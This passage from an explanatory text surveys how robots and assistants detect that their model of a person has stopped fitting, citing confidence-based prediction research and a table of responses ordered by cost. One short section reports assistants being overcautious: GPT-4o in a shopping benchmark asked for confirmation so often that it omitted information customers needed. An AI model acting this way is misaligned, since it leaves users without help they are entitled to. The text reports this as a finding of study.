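Because people adapt, designers have to repeat this exercise after release. Updating the human model with recent behaviour will keep its predictions accurate, but it can also lead the system to the wrong conclusion. If users have stopped reading permission prompts, the updated model will predict their approvals more accurately, and a system that takes approval as a sign of what people want will become more confident that it knows what they want, even though their approvals are now weaker evidence of it.

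## Detecting a departure during the task and responding to it

An AI system has to detect a departure from its human model during the task, sometimes within a second or two, and change what it does, because updating the model after release doesn't help with someone who is behaving differently right now. Researchers developed many of the methods for this on robots that move around people, where a wrong prediction can cause a collision.

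### Confidence in the human model

In the Boltzmann rule, β normally describes how reliably a person does what is best for them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats β as the robot's confidence in its own model of the person. Someone who steps around a puddle that the robot can't see is acting sensibly, but the robot's model gives the detour a low probability. The robot should then trust its predictions less, whatever the reason for the detour.

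The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every action a:

b_new(β) ∝ b_old(β) · π_H(a | s, θ, β)

With a high β, the model predicts that the person will walk straight to the goal, while with a low β it predicts that they could go almost anywhere. The robot averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of its β, so its forecast widens as low values become more probable.

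A version with only two values shows how quickly this works. At each step, a person can walk towards a door, turn left, turn right or go back. The robot's model gives the door a probability of 0.9 and each of the other actions 1/30. The alternative, β = 0, gives all four actions 1/4. If the person turns left, the odds that the model is right are multiplied by

(1/30) / (1/4) = 1/7.5

A robot that starts with 90% confidence in its model of a person has odds of 9 to 1 that the model is right. One surprising action lowers its confidence to 55%, and a second lowers it to 14%. After both, its forecast that the person's next step will be towards the door has fallen from 84% to 34%. Each expected action multiplies the odds by 3.6, so three in a row bring its confidence back up to 88%.

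If the robot keeps giving old observations full weight, this update can be slow to respond when the person's behaviour changes. After 20 expected actions, it would take 14 surprising ones in a row to bring confidence below 50%. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift back towards an even spread, much like the earlier rule for changing goals. If the robot in the example mixes in 5% of an even belief at each step, two surprising actions bring its confidence down to about 32%, however predictably the person acted before.

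### From one quadcopter to a room of people

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter crossing a room where someone was walking. The quadcopter rejected any point on its path where it estimated the chance of a collision to be above 1%. The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three versions of the robot. One version updated its confidence, β, while the other two kept β fixed, one at a high value and the other at a low value.

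When people walked straight to a goal that was in the robot's model, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the updating version kept further away from them and reached its own goal sooner than either fixed version. When people walked to a goal that wasn't in the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the updating version was several seconds faster. The recorded people couldn't react to the robot, so the test didn't show what happens when people and the robot adjust to each other.

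A later paper, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), made the method faster. It replaced the full calculation with 8,192 random samples of what a person might do next, and ran them in parallel on a graphics processor. The faster version produced about 125 forecasts a second for one person. With five people in a real room and more possible goals, it produced 11 a second, enough for a robot that replanned ten times a second.

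### How long detection takes

A robot that starts out too confident in its model takes longer to detect a departure. If the robot in the example starts at 99% confidence, it is still 64% confident after two surprising actions and drops to 19% only after a third.

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, developed a way to calculate such delays in advance. They treat the robot's belief as a state that changes in response to the person's actions. They then work backwards from a target belief, such as 90% certainty that the model is wrong, to find the actions that would lead the robot to it fastest or slowest.

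In a simulated bookshop, the robot's model predicted that a person would walk to the door. The more the robot trusted this model at the start, the longer it took to detect that the model was wrong, even when the person moved in the most revealing way possible. When the robot initially considered the model equally likely to be right or wrong, the shortest detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person stood. The robot observed the person every 0.45 seconds, so it needed two to six observations. In that time, the person could walk 0.5 to 1.6 metres.

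Detection was fast near the door, where someone who didn't want to leave could walk directly away from it. It was harder in a cramped corner, where every move that avoided the shelves could also be the start of a route to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more cautious around people in tight spaces. It should also replan at intervals shorter than the shortest detection time, because otherwise it can't react quickly enough.

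A robot can use the same calculation to decide how long to plan for more than one possible human action. In another simulation, a self-driving car had to turn left while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. The car could prepare for both throughout, or prepare for both at first and then commit to one forecast. The table gives average results. The plans that commit start by treating the two possibilities as equally likely.

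| Plan | Distance left to the car's goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for both throughout | 6.9 m | 0.73 m |
| Commit after 0.33 seconds | 6.1 m | −0.76 m (a collision) |
| Commit after the longest time needed to learn the driver's goal | 3.4 m | 0.55 m |

On average, the car got further without a collision when it waited for the longest learning time. But that time was calculated only for drivers whose every action had a probability of at least 27% given their goal. A driver who departs from the model could keep the car uncertain for longer, so the car still needs to monitor its confidence after it commits.

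### Corrections that fit no known goal

A robot can also use β to judge whether it understands what someone wants. In the first section, a person pushed down on a robot's arm to keep cups close to the table, but none of the robot's possible goals involved distance from the table. Bobu and colleagues have the robot assign a probability to every pairing of a goal with a value of β. If one goal explains a demonstration well, the pairing of that goal with a high β becomes more probable. If none does, the probability spreads across all the goals at the lowest values of β.

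The robot should learn less in the second case because a low β makes the person's movements weaker evidence of their goal. At β = 0, a movement is equally likely whatever the goal, so observing it leaves the robot's belief about the goal unchanged. A learner with a fixed β would still update its belief, and might change something the person was happy with.

For pushes during a task, the robot needs a faster calculation. It compares the person's push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

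β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Suppose someone pushes with a force of 5, and a force of 4.9 would have lowered the cup just as much. The squares of the two forces differ by about 1, so the push looks like a deliberate attempt to lower the cup. If a force of 3 would have been enough, the squares differ by 16 and the estimated confidence is 16 times lower, so most of the push probably had another purpose.

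Bobu and colleagues used pushes with known purposes to turn this estimate into p, the probability that the robot can explain the push. It then updates its weights on the features by

θ_new = θ_old − α · p · ΔΦ

where ΔΦ is how much the push changed the features and α is the normal learning rate. If p is 0.1, the robot learns a tenth as much as usual.

Twelve people tested this by correcting a robot arm as it carried a cup. In two tasks they corrected the cup's height above the table, and in two its tilt. The robot could represent the feature being corrected in only one task of each pair. In that task, the method did about as well as ordinary learning. In the other, it left the robot closer to the intended behaviour than ordinary learning did. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted, probably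 because ignoring a correction doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone should stop and ask when its confidence is low for every goal. A robot doing its own task nearby could carry on without learning from a corrective push, but its arm should still give way, because the person may be protecting something that the robot can't represent.

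The method can miss a departure when two features are correlated. Some participants kept the cup away from their bodies along a path that also avoided a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The method can also assign low confidence when people want something the robot can represent. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, though the goal could be identified from all 12 together.

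### When the partner changes mid-game

A predictable partner can still change strategy. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent for a harder version of Overcooked in which orders expire and dishes can burn. TALENTS sorts the play in recorded games between agents into a few typical strategies and trains to respond well to each.

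During a game, each strategy predicts the partner's next action, such as picking up a plate. TALENTS gives more weight to strategies that predicted the action well, then shares a small fraction of the total weight equally among all strategies. It acts on the strategy with the highest weight. The sharing step, known as *fixed share*, serves the same purpose as the drift in Fisac and colleagues' method.

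In an invented game, a partner can follow one of two strategies, cooking or serving. The partner takes 30 actions that are each twice as likely from a cook, then switches to actions that are each twice as likely from a server. The agent needs 30 of the new actions to return to even odds if it doesn't share weight between the strategies. If it redistributes 5% of the total weight equally between them after each action, serving takes the lead after four.

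The researchers tested this by replacing the partner with a different program halfway through a game. A version without sharing had such high confidence in its estimate of the first partner's strategy that it failed to adjust to the second partner, and its score dropped in the second half.

They also ran a study with 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and an agent trained with a varied population. Participants also trusted it more than the population-trained agent and rated its teamwork as more fluent. However, the mid-game swap used only programs, so it doesn't show how well TALENTS adapts to a person who changes strategy.

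In the Forced Coordination kitchen, TALENTS scored only 28 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 41 for GAMMA and 70 for the population-trained agent. Li and colleagues suspect that an agent built to accommodate many kinds of partner is less effective when success depends on both players keeping to strict roles.

Like any method that chooses from a list, TALENTS picks the closest strategy even when none fits. A designer could add a strategy that gives every action equal probability. If that strategy became the best match, the agent could conclude that its other strategies no longer predicted well, much as a robot can from a low β.

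### Telling a departure from a change of goal

A surprising action can mean that a person has a new goal or that they have become hard to predict. Fisac and colleagues propose that a system tell these apart by updating its beliefs about the person's goal together with its confidence in its predictions.

The person walking to the door in the earlier example might instead be heading for a window on the left. The robot initially assigns a probability of 90% to the door, 5% to the window and 5% to unpredictable behaviour. It expects someone who wants the window to turn towards it 90% of the time. After one turn towards the window, the probabilities are 34%, 51% and 14%, so the robot can't yet be sure. A second step towards the window raises the probability of that goal to 91%. If the person instead goes back the way they came, which neither goal explains, the probability of unpredictable behaviour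 rises to 56%.

This works only if the new goal is on the robot's list. Someone who walks purposefully to an unlisted chair will look unpredictable to the robot. The robot should therefore check whether surprising actions form a pattern. If the person keeps heading the same way, asking about a new goal makes more sense than treating their movements as random. Lu and colleagues' robot also reset its belief whenever someone left a goal they had reached, since that is an obvious moment of change.

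Users can tell a language-model assistant that their goal has changed, but the assistant may still be slow to respond. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measured how many turns agents took to acknowledge a new goal, use a relevant tool and finish the new task. In one set of airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged 92.2% of changes without transferring the customer to a human, while Gemini 2.5 Flash acknowledged 48.6% and often continued with the old plan for several turns. Much stronger models have since replaced both. The simulated customers often announced their changes, so the test is a weaker measure of how well agents detect changes that users don't mention.

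When an agent acknowledges a new goal, it should also undo the choices it based on the old one. If a developer asks for a web page instead of a PDF, the agent should drop the page size it chose for the PDF. The requirements tracker that Zhang and colleagues used removes such choices along with the outdated request. The tracker doesn't need to be a large model. One with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, and extra training raised the score with a 2-billion-parameter tracker from 0.266 to 0.445.

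The user can help too. In a test where the agent used live tools, a changing conversation lowered the partial-credit score by 0.103, but the gap disappeared when the user restated the final request at the end. *OnGoal* (2025) shows users the goals of a conversation as it develops, which could help them notice when the assistant is working towards an old goal.

These language-model methods track what the user is asking for, whereas model confidence measures how well the system predicts what the person will do. A coding agent could combine the two by tracking the developer's request and forecasting whether the developer will accept, edit or undo a patch. If its forecasts start to fail while the request stays the same, its model of the developer is probably wrong.

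### Responses in order of cost

Once confidence falls, the system has to decide how much to change. The table starts with the response that usually costs least.

| Response | Robot near a person | Coding agent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the predictions | Leave more room around the person | Prepare for several possible replies | No remaining plan looks safe |
| Slow down | Reduce speed | Make smaller changes and save each one separately | The delay confuses the person |
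| Ask | Say which correction it couldn't interpret | Name the two instructions that seem to conflict | Nobody answers in time |
| Take an action that is safe whatever the person does | Stop before the junction | Leave the data alone and keep new work in a separate copy | It is already too late to do so |
| Hand back control | Let the person guide the arm | Stop, and list what is finished and what isn't | The person isn't ready to take over |

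The choice depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and how much harm that would do. Suppose that in the walking example, carrying on does 10 units of harm on average if the model is wrong. Slowing down halves that harm but adds a fixed loss of 1, and stopping removes it but adds a fixed loss of 5. At 90% confidence in the model, the robot should carry on, because that has the lowest expected loss, 1. After one surprising action, the expected losses are 4.5 for carrying on, 3.3 for slowing down and 5 for stopping, so it should slow down. After two, they are 8.6, 5.3 and 5, so it should stop. A robot that starts at 99% confidence makes each of these changes one action later.

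Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, simulated a car that widens its predictions of another driver's movements and then brakes. A neural network forecast how the driver would steer and accelerate. As confidence in the forecast fell, the car increased the forecast's spread and worked out everywhere the driver could be within the next three seconds. Calculating this from scratch while driving would take too long, so the researchers trained a second network beforehand to give the answer for any spread. Each check took about 4 milliseconds.

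In one scene, the car approached a junction at 21 metres per second while another driver began an unexpected U-turn. With confidence updates, it detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked to a halt in time. Without them, it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could, because it needed at least 22 metres to stop from that speed. In a second scene, where a driver ignored a stop sign, the car detected the danger at 48 metres with confidence updates and at 6 metres without them, and again avoided a crash only with the updates.

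Nakamura and Bansal chose these two scenes because the forecasts were likely to fail there, and they tuned the lowest confidence setting by hand to work in both. The results show what early detection can achieve, but not how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

A safe action is useful only while the system can still take it. If the car had noticed the U-turn one second later, it would have had 31 metres left and would have had to brake much harder. Similarly, a coding agent should check its confidence before running an irreversible command, while it can still leave the data alone.

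Widening the predictions can also make the system less safe if it applies a fixed probability limit. If a forecast spreads evenly over an area 200 times the size of the region a robot must avoid, the chance of finding the person in any one such region is 0.5%. A robot with a 1% limit would treat the whole area as safe, so it also needs a minimum distance or a speed limit that doesn't depend on the forecast.

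Handing back control comes last because it requires the most from the person, who may not have been following the task. The 737 MAX crews had to work out what the aircraft was doing while several alarms sounded at once. A system that is likely to need to hand over control should do so early, explain why, and keep things safe until the person confirms they have taken over. Handing over makes little sense if the person's condition caused the departure, as when a driver has fallen asleep.

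The order can change with the situation. A coding agent can often ask a question more easily than it can slow down a long job, while a self-driving car has no time to ask another driver what they intend. When an action is hard to reverse, the system should go straight to the safe option.

### False alarms and too much caution

Even a correct model will sometimes cause false alarms. In the walking example, the model predicts that 10% of actions will be surprising. If the robot stops whenever it sees two surprising actions in a row, it has a 60% chance of stopping at least once in 100 actions when nothing is wrong. Waiting for three in a row cuts this to about 8%, but every real departure then goes unnoticed for at least one more action. False alarms do little harm if the robot's first response is to leave a little more room, but the robot needs stronger evidence before it hands over control.

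Too much caution can stop the work. When Lu and colleagues' robot moved among several people, its predictions of their movements covered most of the free floor, and it became too hesitant. The researchers fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone who appeared to be standing still. This freed up space but assumed that such a person wouldn't suddenly rush off. The experiments included some near misses, which the researchers attributed to tracking errors and wrong models.

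They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, so caution can create more surprises. For example, if a robot slows down to let someone pass, the person may slow down to let the robot pass, and neither does what the other expected. *AToM* (2025) reports a similar problem at a doorway, where a robot with one inaccurate predictor tended to wait even when the person intended to wait for it. Another predictor modelled people as walking straight to their goals and made the robot too cautious, while two others made it faster but let it come closer to people. *AToM*'s method models how people's expectations of the robot change over repeated meetings to predict when they will give way.

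Assistants can be too cautious. In one set of Rana and colleagues' shopping tasks, GPT-4o asked customers for confirmation so often that it left out information they needed, and its communication score fell to 11%.

The system also needs a rule for returning to normal. In Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn scene, confidence recovered as the other driver's path became clear. Recovery took longer when the researchers made the low-confidence forecast less spread out, probably because ordinary driving then fitted both forecasts almost equally well. Designers can set different rules for different actions. After misreading a request to delete files, a coding agent might go back to normal editing once a few of the user's replies fit its model, but keep asking before it deletes anything for the rest of the session.
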